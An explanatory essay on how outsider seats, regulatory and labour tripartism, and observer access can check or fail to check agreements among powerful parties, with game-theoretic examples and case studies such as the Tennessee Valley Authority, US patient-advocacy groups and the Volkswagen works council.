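# Outsider seats, tripartism and multistakeholder bodies as checks on agreements among the powerful

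## Why outsiders are given seats, and what powers a seat can carry

An outsider seat is a formal place, on a body that makes or supervises an agreement, for people whom the agreement affects and who would otherwise have no say in it. Examples include a customer's seat on a marketing board, a union official's on a safety committee and a charity's on a standards council. The usual reason for creating one is that an agreement among powerful parties can be partly good for everybody and partly good only for them, and outsiders have trouble telling which parts are which. The same worry now comes up about agreements among AI developers.

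In an invented case, three firms make nearly all the weedkiller sold in a region. Each has a stronger product ready, but has some reason to fear that it will get into the groundwater. No firm wants to hold back alone, because the other two would take its customers. So they sign a coordination agreement, in which rivals commit to limit or align what they do. They agree not to sell the new products for three years while a laboratory tests them. This protects everyone who drinks from a well, but it also means that no firm has to fear a rival's better product, and the price of the old weedkiller can go up. The firms may even add a clause against discounts during the testing period.

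Suppose that waiting costs each firm 10 million in lost sales, while a clause raising prices on the old product brings each firm 15 million. Together, the delay and the price clause gain each firm 5 million, so the firms have no reason to separate the two or to ask whether two years of testing would be enough. They can also truthfully call the deal a safety agreement.

An outsider with some power could demand the delay without the price clause. But on these numbers the firms might then refuse to sign, and the new product would go on sale at once. A farmer who buys weedkiller and a family with a well will disagree about how much private gain to tolerate for the sake of the public gain.

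The three firms are the insiders, the parties who make an agreement and have the power to carry it out. The outsiders include customers, who pay the higher price, and workers, who lose shifts at the plant that was going to make the new product. A smaller rival may be unable to afford the testing standard the three firms have set, or it may benefit from the high prices. A neighbouring state shares the aquifer but signed nothing. People not yet born will drink from it too, but somebody else has to speak for them, and nobody can ask them whether that person did it well.

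To represent such a crowd, Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) recommends choosing, for each arena, the group best able to fight for what a particular law protects. They advise against looking for a group that embodies the public interest, and they expect the chosen group will usually have private interests of its own. Their examples include an association of car rental firms to press for better cars, and flour millers to oppose a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat prices high. By that logic, a farmers' cooperative would be a good opponent of the price clause but might be useless or even harmful on the groundwater.

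### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

A chair in the room can come with very different rights. In the weedkiller case they would work roughly like this:

1. Notice and comment. The firms publish a draft and outsiders send in objections by a certain date. The firms have to wait for the date. Nothing in the bare power makes them change a word.
2. Observation. An outsider attends the meetings or sees the documents, without a vote. She learns that there is a price clause, which a published summary might leave out, and if the confidentiality rules allow it she can tell a regulator or a newspaper.
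3. Advice that must be answered. The firms have to reply with reasons before they decide. They can still refuse, but the refusal leaves a document that somebody can hold against them later.
4. A minority vote. Put two outsiders on a board with the three firms. If the firms stick together they win three to two every time. If one firm breaks ranks, the outsiders can decide the matter.
5. A veto. Nothing passes without the outsiders' consent.
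6. Standing to challenge, with a remedy. Standing is the right to bring a challenge before a court, panel or regulator. The remedy is what that tribunal can then order, such as striking out the price clause or making the firms repay their customers. Standing without a remedy is an expensive way of commenting.

This order is rough. A veto is good for blocking an agreement but poor for shaping its terms, and its strength depends on how willing its holder is to go without an agreement. If no agreement means that the new weedkiller goes on sale next month, the firms know that the delegate for the well owners won't use her veto, and the price clause stays in. Standing to sue comes last because it still works after the meeting is over and doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. But a lawsuit can easily take longer than a three-year delay, so someone in a hurry might prefer the veto.

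Ayres and Braithwaite say that legal rights alone don't solve weaker parties' problem. The scheme fails where those parties have no power base and no information, so Ayres and Braithwaite also want the state to pay for technical consultants.

### Arnstein's ladder

The distinction between real and token participation comes from Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, and she took her cases from it and from urban renewal and anti-poverty work. She defined participation as power for people whom politics had shut out, who would share in setting goals, spending money and running programmes. Without a redistribution of power, she wrote, participation was an "empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

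Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to "educate" or "cure" the residents. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are forms of tokenism. Under placation, residents can advise indefinitely, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of citizen power. In a partnership, the two sides negotiate under ground rules that neither can change alone.

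Two of her cases show that the number of seats outsiders hold does little to determine their influence. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds for small children. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, and the city proposed four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. When several black representatives raised this, an official answered with a long technical account of costs per square foot. Most of the residents couldn't follow it, and they endorsed the city's plan. Nearly all of them were going to three to five meetings a week at the time.

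In Philadelphia the residents' organisation held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, so the other six members could outvote it. Arnstein still counted Philadelphia as a partnership. The organisation had a subcontract worth more than $20,000 a month, which it used to pay its leaders for their time and to hire its own planners and organisers. No plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had resolved their differences by negotiation. Federal law left the final decision to the council.

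The ladder ranks consultation as a token rung, but in Denver consultation alone changed a plan, which makes the ladder hard to read as a scale of results. Planners there thought residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to create credit institutions instead.

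Arnstein called her ladder a simplification, said that the real world might have 150 rungs, and warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. She also left out what she considered the biggest obstacles, including racism and paternalism among the powerful and weak organisation among the powerless. The ladder has two more limits when applied to agreements among rivals. None of its eight rungs is a right to sue, and the top rung hardly applies, because if outsiders took full control of the weedkiller pact, the firms could leave and the pact would soon collapse.

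### Tokenism, capture and the two tripartisms

Tokenism here means a seat that gives the appearance of participation but cannot affect the decision. This definition is a little narrower than Arnstein's, and it does not include Denver.

A seat with real power, unlike a token one, is worth capturing. Capture means that a body or representative ends up serving the interests it was meant to check. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define the regulatory kind strictly. Rules, or the way officials apply them, must move repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs an account of the public interest that could be proved wrong, evidence of a shift away from it, and evidence that the industry's efforts plausibly caused a good part of that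 shift. A benefit to the industry, such as the 5 million that each weedkiller firm gains, does not by itself show capture.

They also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, from strong capture, where it would be better off if the rules were scrapped or entirely replaced. A delay that runs a year too long and includes a price clause could well be weak capture, which is a reason to keep the agreement and repair it.

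Insiders sometimes hope for both tokenism and capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He argued that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, though its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which people have quoted ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, proves only that one interested observer predicted it.

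Two literatures use the word "tripartism" for different things. Regulatory tripartism is Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal to add a public interest group as a third party between regulator and firm, on the theory that a third party can break up a cosy deal between the two. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Ayres and Braithwaite designed this mainly for enforcing rules that a legislature has already settled.

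Labour tripartism is governance shared by governments, employers and workers, as in the International Labour Organization (ILO). The ILO's *National Tripartite Social Dialogue* (2013), a guide for member states, treats the three as equal and independent partners. This means that each side's views get equal consideration, though the sides need not have equal numbers or identical responsibilities. Other civil society groups can join under the label "tripartism plus", but the ILO insists that they are a different kind of participant and that their presence must not dilute the original three.

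The two ideas overlap in workplace safety, where Ayres and Braithwaite would let elected union representatives accompany the inspector, question him at the closing conference, receive his report and take enforcement action themselves if he doesn't. Elsewhere they differ, because a bargain that suits employers, unions and a labour ministry can still harm customers, who have no seat in the classic labour model.

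### Did the seat change the decision?

The test for any seat is whether the insiders would have decided differently without it. This test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what they would have decided. Organisations tend to report what they can count, such as attendance, or ask about, such as satisfaction. Arnstein complained in 1969 that officials measured participation by how many people came to meetings, took brochures home or answered a questionnaire. She wrote that those people had only "participated in participation".

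Experimental evidence shows that attendance at meetings can rise with very little other effect. Olken (2005), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials account for their spending. Participation rose by about 40 percent. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, reports an average of 29 villagers from outside the local elite at each meeting, against 16 in comparison villages. Engineers then dug core samples from the finished roads, estimated what each had really cost, and compared that with the village's accounts. The invitations did not measurably reduce missing money overall. Telling a village that a government audit was certain, when the usual chance was about 4 percent,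 cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points.

Invitations reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up about three-quarters of spending. Villagers knew less about the wage fraud than about the materials fraud, so Olken suspects that motive explains the difference. Workers stood to get stolen wages back, while nobody in particular owned the missing gravel. These averages combine villages that had an audit coming with villages that did not, so they could hide an effect in places where nobody else was checking.

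Satisfaction also misleads, because it can rise when the decision stays the same. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either at small meetings, where officials and group representatives dominated, or by a direct vote of all adults. Each village proposed one general project and one chosen by women. Direct votes made villagers much more satisfied and more willing to contribute labour and materials, but did not change the type of general project. Satisfaction rose even after Olken controlled for which project had won and how well it matched people's preferences.

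Voting did move the women's projects to poorer parts of the village, though the types of project chosen moved closer to what village elites said they wanted. Both sets of villages drew up their lists of candidate projects in the same way, and villagers could vote only for projects on the list. Satisfaction is worth having for its own sake, and a project is better when people are willing to help build it. But satisfaction is almost worthless as evidence of a check on insiders, who would welcome a procedure that made everyone happier with a decision without changing it.

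Comparison gets closer to an answer. Random assignment is best but very rare, since the parties to a decision normally choose their own decision rules. That leaves comparing places that have a seat with places that don't, or the same place before and after a reform. Either comparison can mislead. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry residents forced the city to do so. If those cities later produced better plans, the residents' anger and organising might have caused both the better plans and the seats.

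Using both comparisons at once helps. Suppose weedkiller prices rise by 4 percent a year in ten regions, and five of the regions then add outsiders to their boards. The next year, prices rise by 5 percent in the reformed regions and by 7 percent in the others, because a farming boom has pushed up demand everywhere. Before-and-after figures from the reformed regions alone make the seats look harmful. Comparing the reformed regions with the others suggests that the seats slowed the price rise by two percentage points, provided nothing else separated the two groups.

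Comparing outcomes can also reveal influence that doesn't appear in the minutes. Insiders who expect an outsider to object may soften their draft before she sees it, so her seat can change the agreement without a recorded objection or lost vote. But this comparison tests an outsider's power, and she can pass without improving the result. A farmers' delegate who got the price clause removed by trading away a year of testing would pass, even though the families with wells would be worse off.

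## How a third party can break collusion, and how it can be bought

A regulator and a firm that deal with each other for years may come to trust each other, which makes rules cheaper to enforce, but they may also start doing each other favours at the public's expense. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991), whose argument also forms the third chapter of *Responsive Regulation*, starts from the observation that the same conditions encourage both.

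Their evidence is a survey of 96 Australian regulators that Braithwaite had carried out with Peter Grabosky. Agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors to the same firms, or hired many inspectors from the industry. Repeated contact can give people a reason to behave well, but it is just as useful to people who want to break the law together. An official can collect a bribe every year instead of once, and the two sides can test each other gradually before either takes much risk. For the same reason, anyone looking for corruption in a police force should check the squads that deal with gambling and prostitution before those that chase burglars.

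The usual precautions against collusion are to rotate inspectors and give them less discretion, but both also destroy the useful kind of cooperation. A new inspector has no history with the firm, and one who must follow the rulebook can't accept a cheaper and cleaner process that isn't in it. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the long relationship and the wide discretion, and add a third party.

### The game between regulator and firm

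The argument uses a simple model from the political scientist John Scholz. A firm can comply with the spirit of a pollution rule or evade it, and the regulator can be flexible about technicalities or enforce every one. In Scholz's illustrative payoffs, the regulator wants to raise the tons of sulphur removed each year, and the firm wants to cut its annual costs.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces to the letter |
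|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in spirit | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator gets 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So if they meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma and end up with 75 tons and a bill of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million.

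Repeated dealings can lead a firm and its regulator to cooperate. Suppose each side cooperates as long as the other does and retaliates when the other stops, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Suppose also that evading the rules saves the firm $1 million this year but costs it an extra $1 million every year afterwards. Complying is then better for the firm if it gives each year more than half the weight of the year before. That weight falls if the firm doubts that it will face the same regulator again, so rotating inspectors weakens its incentive to comply.

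Ayres and Braithwaite then add capture. Lobbying makes the regulator care about the firm's profits as well as the public's gain, and a number α between 0 and 1 measures how much:

regulator's payoff = (1 − α) × public's payoff + α × firm's payoff

At α = 0 the regulator ignores the firm's interests, and at α = 1 it considers only those interests. In an invented example, with both sides' payoffs in the same units, the firm and the public each get 8 if the firm and the regulator cooperate and 6 if they fight. If one side exploits the other's good faith, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. The firm moves first, choosing whether to comply before the inspector arrives.

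- Below α = 0.2, the regulator can't resist squeezing a firm that complies. The firm expects this and evades, so they fight and get 6 each.
- Between 0.2 and 0.6, the regulator leaves a good firm alone, because 10 for the public and nothing for the firm now looks worse to it than 8 each. It still punishes an evader. The firm therefore complies, and both get 8.
- Above 0.6, the regulator would sooner put up with evasion than fight. The firm evades and gets 10, and the public gets nothing.

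So a moderate amount of capture is good for everyone. This is possible because the regulator at α = 0 ignored the firm's welfare, which is part of society's. Ayres and Braithwaite call the move from fighting to cooperation "efficient capture". In the two bad kinds, the regulator ends up tolerating evasion. They call it "zero-sum capture" if the two sides were fighting beforehand and "inefficient capture" if they were cooperating. The total in the example falls from 12 to 10 in the zero-sum case, so the name is generous, as Ayres and Braithwaite agree. The range of α in which capture helps can also disappear. If the public gets hardly more from a fight than from being cheated, a regulator stops punishing evaders at a very low α, before α is high enough for it to leave good firms alone.

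If the model is taken literally, a bribe that moved a regulator from 0.1 to 0.4 would be acceptable. The paper rejects this because an official who decides for money is deciding in the wrong way, even if the result is good. It favors getting the same result through a professional culture in which colleagues disapprove equally of hounding a cooperative firm and of letting a cheat go.

### Adding a third party

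The public interest group has three powers in the game. It can use the regulator's information to tell whether the firm is evading, and its place at the negotiating table lets it object before a deal is done. The third power, standing to prosecute, matters most, because a lenient regulator no longer protects the firm if someone else can impose the penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite expect groups to rarely sue, since lawsuits are expensive and negotiating gets them more, but they doubt anyone would listen to a negotiating group that had no right to sue.

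The group also changes the regulator's position, because it can expose the regulator for letting an evader off. A regulator that decides to be strict can stay on reasonable terms with the firm by telling it that the group would have prosecuted anyway.

If several groups can each enforce the law, the firm has to buy off all of them, because any group it misses can still act against it. Each added group raises the firm's costs but not its profit from evasion.

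Suppose that insiders gain 10 from a harmful deal, and that each group able to block it wants 3 to stay silent. Leaving aside the regulator's price, buying one group's silence leaves the insiders with 7, and buying three groups' silence leaves them with 1. Buying four would cost 12, so they would lose 2 and drop the deal.

This argument assumes that every group knows about the deal and can stop it alone. If the groups decide by majority, the insiders need to buy only three of the four, which again costs 9. It also assumes that every group charges the same price of 3, although a group that knew the other two had settled could ask for almost 4. The gain must stay at 10, since a deal worth 100 would still be profitable with 33 groups. Finally, the groups must be separate sellers, because a donor who already funds all four may get their silence for the price of one.

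The scheme can also stop useful deals. If four groups each charge 3 to let a deal through, the insiders would have to pay 12 for a deal worth 10 to them, so they will drop it whether it is useful or harmful. The scheme therefore needs groups that object to harm and don't simply charge for every deal.

On the other hand, some people can't be bribed. *Responsive Regulation* suggests that only a foolish company would offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. If each group has a one in ten chance of being like him, and the insiders can't tell which groups are, the chance that every group can be bribed is about 73 percent with three groups and about 35 percent with ten. One refusal wastes whatever the insiders have paid the rest. Rewards can also raise the bribe a group would demand. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, suggests fees for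 successful private prosecutions where the state is weak. A group that would earn a fee of 4 by prosecuting won't accept a bribe of 3 to stay silent.

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter cite the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who showed that dividing information among separate regulators can make collusion more expensive. But Moss and Carpenter also draw a caveat from Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries such as finance. The problem in these industries may be that nobody outside them understands them, and splitting the regulator leaves each part with less expertise and more need of the industry's help. Several consumer groups would have the same problem if none of them had an engineer.

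### Contestability

The simplest version of tripartism gives the seat to one group, chosen by the state or by a council of such groups. On the numbers above, insiders could buy that group for 3. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on contestability to prevent this. Rival groups can compete for the seat, so a group that sells out risks losing it.

The idea comes from economics. A company with a market to itself may still keep prices low if a rival could easily move in. *Tripartism* concedes that real markets seldom work this way, and several studies of American airline routes rejected the theory's predictions. The paper expresses hope that the idea will work better in politics, where another group can ask for the seat, a member can stand against the group's leader, and a group that has stayed out can threaten to come in. If all this worked perfectly, insiders would have to keep paying off newcomers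 forever to protect their agreement.

*Tripartism* gives one worked example, from the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, where a co-author was in the early 1980s. The federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the country's standards committees at a time, so it relied on the standards association to say when a new standard raised a safety question. The association had good reason to be honest, since the federation would probably find out later if it wasn't and make trouble. Sometimes the federation turned down a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might still turn up.

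This account comes from a sympathetic source describing his own organisation, and he doesn't name a standard that came out differently. Ross Cheit, who studied American safety standards, wrote that under an interest-group theory of administrative law, what matters is who takes part, not who could have. The two views are easier to reconcile if a group can threaten to join a committee only if it knows what the committee is doing, for example because it gets the minutes.

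Contestability also depends on who picks the group, because a captured regulator would pick a tame one. *Tripartism* reports two proposals for taking the choice away from the regulator. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers wanted political parties to name the favoured groups in their election platforms. Philippe Schmitter proposed giving every citizen a voucher to give to a group, so that the state could favour the group that collected the most. Both proposals reward popularity, which may not help a few hundred families with wells.

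### Groups that attack too much, or too little

A group that nobody can buy may still do harm by attacking firms that behave well. Ayres and Braithwaite treat this as the main objection to their scheme and answer that excluding groups makes them behave worse. Only a group that can see what a firm does can reward good conduct by holding back, and on Scholz's numbers an attack removes 25 more tons whether the firm is honest or not. Leaders who are shut out also have nothing to show their members except a noisy fight.

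The one statistical study they discuss suggests the opposite. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers filed more complaints. But workers may well complain more because enforcement is bad, and having a right to complain is very different from having a seat.

Third parties seem to be weak more often than they are bought. Joseph Rees studied an American experiment in which joint committees of managers and workers took over much of the work of safety inspection. Most problems were easy, and the committees solved them without asking what the regulations required. This mattered because the programme's designers thought that enforcing the regulations could prevent only 40 to 60 percent of injuries that cost working time. In serious disputes, however, managers would agree only to what the workers could prove the regulations required,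 and workers sometimes deferred to a manager who gave no reasons. *Responsive Regulation* concludes from cases like this that outsiders can more often hope to be credible watchdogs than equal partners.

### Influence that costs nothing

*Self-interest and responsive regulation* (1993) argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the "subtle and multifarious influences" of interest groups. It concludes that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

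The book had already conceded part of this. Its model assumes that capture results from money spent on lobbying, but the book admits that this is often false. Officials dislike conflict and will tolerate a lot to avoid it. People in a market economy may come to believe that what suits big companies suits the country. A group's leader may in effect serve someone outside the game, such as a political party that can offer a career. Moss and Carpenter discuss a similar mechanism, "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's view of the world and sincerely believe that they are serving the public.

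If several groups share the industry's outlook, its influence over them is free, so influencing four costs no more than influencing one. The best safeguard in *Responsive Regulation* is publicity, because members who can see what their representative obtained can replace her. The book doesn't expect many people to read the reports, but at the Australian consumer federation a few readers, mostly staff and executive members, were enough to remove a representative now and then. Such readers would notice laziness or an obvious sell-out, but they are much less likely to notice a belief they share.

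Some evidence favours the outsiders. Moss and Carpenter cite Gunnar Trumbull's case studies, in which consumers and other scattered interests organised far better than theory predicts, helped by their public legitimacy. They also cite Daniel Schwarcz, who found that consumer representation depends on representatives who share a purpose and are backed by organisations with legitimacy and expertise. So the critique seems right that a legal seat can't be enough by itself, but too pessimistic if it means that a seat can't help.

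Few places have tried the full proposal. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, a review of Braithwaite's work, Scott writes that the book's ideas about the state had the most influence, while policymakers and scholars were slower to take up its ideas about community groups. Evidence on whether insiders can buy or absorb outsiders therefore comes from institutions that share only some of the proposal's features.

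### Farmers, patients and a works council

In 1933 the US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to build dams and develop a poor region, and the agency promised to work through local people. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick studied this as a case of co-optation, by which he meant bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership to head off a threat to it. The TVA ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. This arrangement won the agency local allies for its more controversial business of selling public electricity. In return, the agricultural interests turned the agency against other federal programmes, including one for poor farmers, and weakened its policy of keeping the land around the reservoirs publicly owned.

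The TVA didn't need to bribe anyone. It gave real influence to local people who could have hurt it, while poorer farmers, who couldn't, got little. Selznick distinguished this from purely formal co-optation, in which outsiders share the appearance of authority and take some of the blame. In terms of the game, the agency chose its own third party, a strong one, and other outsiders lost out.

Patient groups lobby on matters such as which drugs insurers must cover, and officials often treat them as the voice of the sick. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) looked at 104 large American groups and found that 83 percent took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Penn Medicine's account of the study adds that 37 of the 104 had at least one industry executive on the board. Of the 59 groups that published amounts, 23 received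 at least $1 million a year. Only 12 groups had published a policy on such conflicts. The 83 percent is a minimum, because 13 of the 18 groups that reported no industry money didn't disclose their donors at all, according to KFF Health News' *Patient Advocacy Groups Rake In Donations From Pharma*.

Smaller groups depend less on industry. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* (2017) describes a survey of leaders from a random sample of groups, whose median revenue was nearly $300,000. About 67 percent reported receiving industry money, and 12 percent of those got more than half their funds from it. Only 8 percent of the leaders said they felt pressure to conform to corporate donors' interests. This may be an undercount, because few people like to admit to such pressure, and a leader who already agrees with her donors won't feel any.

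These figures don't show that any group changed its position for money. Patients and drug companies both want insurers to pay for drugs, and a company can give to groups that already agree with it. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a shift away from the public interest as well as a payment. But the funding undermines the idea that each extra group is a separate obstacle. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, a review of the literature, reports that most patient organisations don't depend financially on industry, but that in Denmark and Sweden a few drug companies provide most of the industry's funding for such groups. Ten groups with the same three donors may count as rather fewer than ten in the illustration.

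Conflict-of-interest rules can miss indirect ties to industry. The US Food and Drug Administration puts a consumer representative on its advisory committees, as the law requires, and since 1991 it has appointed patient representatives too. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* points out that the agency mostly checks whether members themselves have financial ties to companies. Few patient and consumer representatives do, and they are more likely to be linked to companies through an organisation that takes industry money.

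Tracing influence down such a chain is hard. *A hidden web of policy influence* follows payments to Britain's all-party parliamentary groups, which are informal groups of legislators with a shared interest. Between 2012 and 2018, 57 patient organisations with industry funding gave these groups help in kind worth about £986,000 and received nearly £28 million from drug companies. The totals show where the industry might have bought access indirectly, but each case would need a closer look. The UK Sepsis Trust gave the groups about £71,000 of help and had only about £5,000 from the industry, so most of its support can't have been drug money passed along. Breast Cancer Now, by contrast, received £3.8 million and gave £34,000.

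The Volkswagen affair, which came to light in 2005, was much cruder. A German works council is an elected body that represents employees, and management needs its consent for some decisions. Klaus Volkert chaired Volkswagen's works council and sat on the company's supervisory board as a worker director. Over about a decade he received nearly €2 million in secret bonuses authorised by the personnel director, Peter Hartz. The company also paid for pleasure trips and prostitutes for members of the council. In 2007 a court gave Hartz a suspended sentence and a fine, and in 2008 Volkert was sentenced to two years and nine months in prison.

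The convictions prove that the payments were made. It would be harder to prove that the workers lost a particular decision because of them. The case also shows a limit of contestability. Volkert had to win elections, so in principle his rivals could have replaced him at any time, but the voters didn't know about the money. A company that wants the goodwill of a large workforce may also find it cheap to pay off one representative.

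### Negotiated rulemaking

Negotiated rulemaking, used in the United States since the 1980s, is closer to tripartism. An agency brings companies, campaigners and officials together to draft a rule by consensus. Critics feared that this would favour whoever could afford the most lawyers and experts, and that an agency could fix the result by choosing the participants. Under a 1990 law, the agency must announce the negotiation, anyone the rule would significantly affect can apply for a place, and those turned away can watch. The draft then goes out for public comment like any other proposed rule, and courts apply their usual standard of review.

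Cary Coglianese's *Assessing Consensus* (1997) compared negotiated rules with ordinary ones at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found no significant saving in time and no fall in lawsuits. His comparison offers little evidence about who gained from the rules. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, defend the process with a study that Laura Langbein had carried out with Neil Kerwin. Langbein and Kerwin surveyed participants in both kinds of EPA rulemaking. Those who had negotiated reported learning more, thought the rules better and were more satisfied, even allowing for how much each rule had benefited their own organisation. Still, 95 percent of them named something they disliked about the process.

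Smaller and poorer groups found it harder to decide whether to take part, bore a disproportionate share of the costs, and said they lacked the resources of the richer parties. But Freeman and Langbein report that this didn't seem to give the richer parties undue influence over the outcome. In both negotiations and ordinary rulemaking, participants named the EPA and big business as the most influential parties, and they were slightly more likely to see environmental groups as too influential in negotiations.

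This is evidence against the fear that money always gives participants power over the text. But it concerns perceptions, and nobody measured whether the rules were better for the public. It also leaves out groups too poor to take part. Satisfaction can rise without any change in the decision, as it did in Olken's Indonesian villages. And a poor group that matches a rich one only by exhausting its staff may not be able to do so again.

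Participants had about the same influence over the EPA whether they negotiated with it or submitted written comments. Freeman and Langbein take this as evidence against capture, because negotiating gave lobbyists no extra influence. The finding is less encouraging for outsiders who hoped a seat at the table would give them more influence than written comments, which are also much cheaper for a small group.

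## What observers without a vote can achieve

People whom an American agency turned away from a negotiated rulemaking could still watch it. Watching takes fewer resources than negotiating, and insiders can more easily allow it because observers can't block anything. Observers' power depends on what other people do with the information they pass on, such as what a draft says or who is asking for what. Those people then punish the insiders for the bad parts of the deal, perhaps by boycotting a firm or voting out a minister.

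For this to work, she must get into the bargaining room, or see its papers, while the terms can still change. She also needs permission to report, which a confidentiality agreement can take away (evaluators placed inside AI companies may have the same problem), and an audience with some power over the insiders. In the weedkiller case, she would do better to tell the farmers' cooperative about the price clause than to tell the families with wells, because the families buy too little weedkiller to have much influence.

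A weakness at any step weakens the whole threat. The price clause was worth 15 million to each firm. Suppose the observer has an even chance of succeeding at each of three steps: seeing the clause, being free to report it, and finding an audience that acts. The clause then causes trouble one time in eight, so the trouble must cost each firm more than 120 million to make the clause not worth the risk. If she is certain to see the clause, that threshold falls to 60 million.

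### Who gets in

Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues combined statistics with case studies in *The Opening Up of International Organizations* (2013) to map where international organisations let outsiders in. Their data, described in a companion article, *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (2014), cover formal access to 298 bodies in fifty organisations from 1950 to 2010. The outsiders include companies and foundations as well as non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

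Access grew in every region and policy field. The article explains the differences between organisations mainly by how much they needed what outsiders could offer, how democratic their member states were, and how much those states worried about their sovereignty. It gives less weight to a new norm of participation, arguing that earlier research had overrated it. If that is right, access goes first to useful outsiders, who may not be those with the most to lose. The data are on formal rules, so they can't show whether an observer's presence changed anyone's decision.

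For *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 400 NGOs active in five international organisations and interviewed officials. They argue that NGOs gain influence when they supply information that officials lack and officials give them access in return. They compare this explanation with others based on money, networks of allies and rousing the public.

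Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How to be heard as a small fish in a big pond* (2016) turns the results into advice for an imaginary NGO that wants the UN's environment programme to protect Madagascar's mangroves. It advises the NGO to share what it knows about local practices, get involved early, when NGOs have the most influence, and work with other groups, such as those in Sri Lanka, where the law protects all mangroves.

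The survey relies on NGOs' own answers, and an NGO has reasons to overrate its influence. Influence might also lead to access, since officials are likely to invite groups they already listen to. Even if the finding is right, it describes the power to advise insiders, which is different from the power to expose them. An NGO that gets in by being helpful may lose its place if it embarrasses its hosts, so an observer may have to choose between the two.

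### What an audience does to the bargaining

Openness can also make an agreement worse. David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) uses a game-theoretic model to compare bargaining in public with bargaining in private. In the model, a negotiator represents people who can't be sure she shares their interests. If they can watch, she has a reason to take a harder line than she thinks wise, because a concession could look like disloyalty. Talks then break down more often. Privacy lets a loyal negotiator compromise, but it also lets a disloyal one agree to terms that hurt the people she represents.

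An invented example shows how publicity can help or hurt a country. A minister can accept a compromise worth 6 to her country, or hold out for 10 with a 40 percent chance of getting it and nothing otherwise. Holding out is worth 4 on average, so in private a loyal minister takes the 6. In public, she holds out to protect her career, because voters might suspect that she gave in too soon if she compromised. Publicity then leaves the country 2 worse off on average. A minister who secretly serves an industry would, in private, accept a deal worth only 2 to the country. In public she has to hold out as well, which leaves the country 2 better off on average. On these numbers, negotiating in public is better only if more than half of ministers are disloyal.

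Negotiators can posture even when no one doubts their loyalty. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models a case where the people at home are unsure how skilled their negotiator is. If they can watch the whole process, a less skilled negotiator bargains more aggressively to look more skilled than she is. If they see only the result, she has less reason to.

Observers also give negotiators a reason to bargain elsewhere. *Negotiating with your mouth full* argues that as formal meetings open up, governments have an incentive to move sensitive and domestically contested subjects to informal settings. It studies this using data from 1990 to 2019 on informal breaks in the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet. Governments could also move whole subjects to informal organisations. Squatrito and Sommerer note in *Informal governance and transnational access in world politics*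 that the number of informal intergovernmental organisations has grown, though governments have plenty of other reasons to favour them.

A laboratory experiment suggests that much depends on whether negotiators can talk in private. In Agranov and Tergiman's *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, people bargained with the option of sending private messages. When they had to compete with each other, they used these messages to seek favours from whoever held power and to make backroom deals. When the experimenters made all communication public, competition fell and the shares became more equal. But the experimenters could prevent private communication, which nobody can do at an international conference.

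This is a good argument for choosing carefully what observers see. Publishing each draft would let outsiders see that a price clause had been added, without giving every negotiator an audience to perform for. But it would also hide who had asked for the clause, which is often what outsiders most need to know.

### Observers at the UN climate talks

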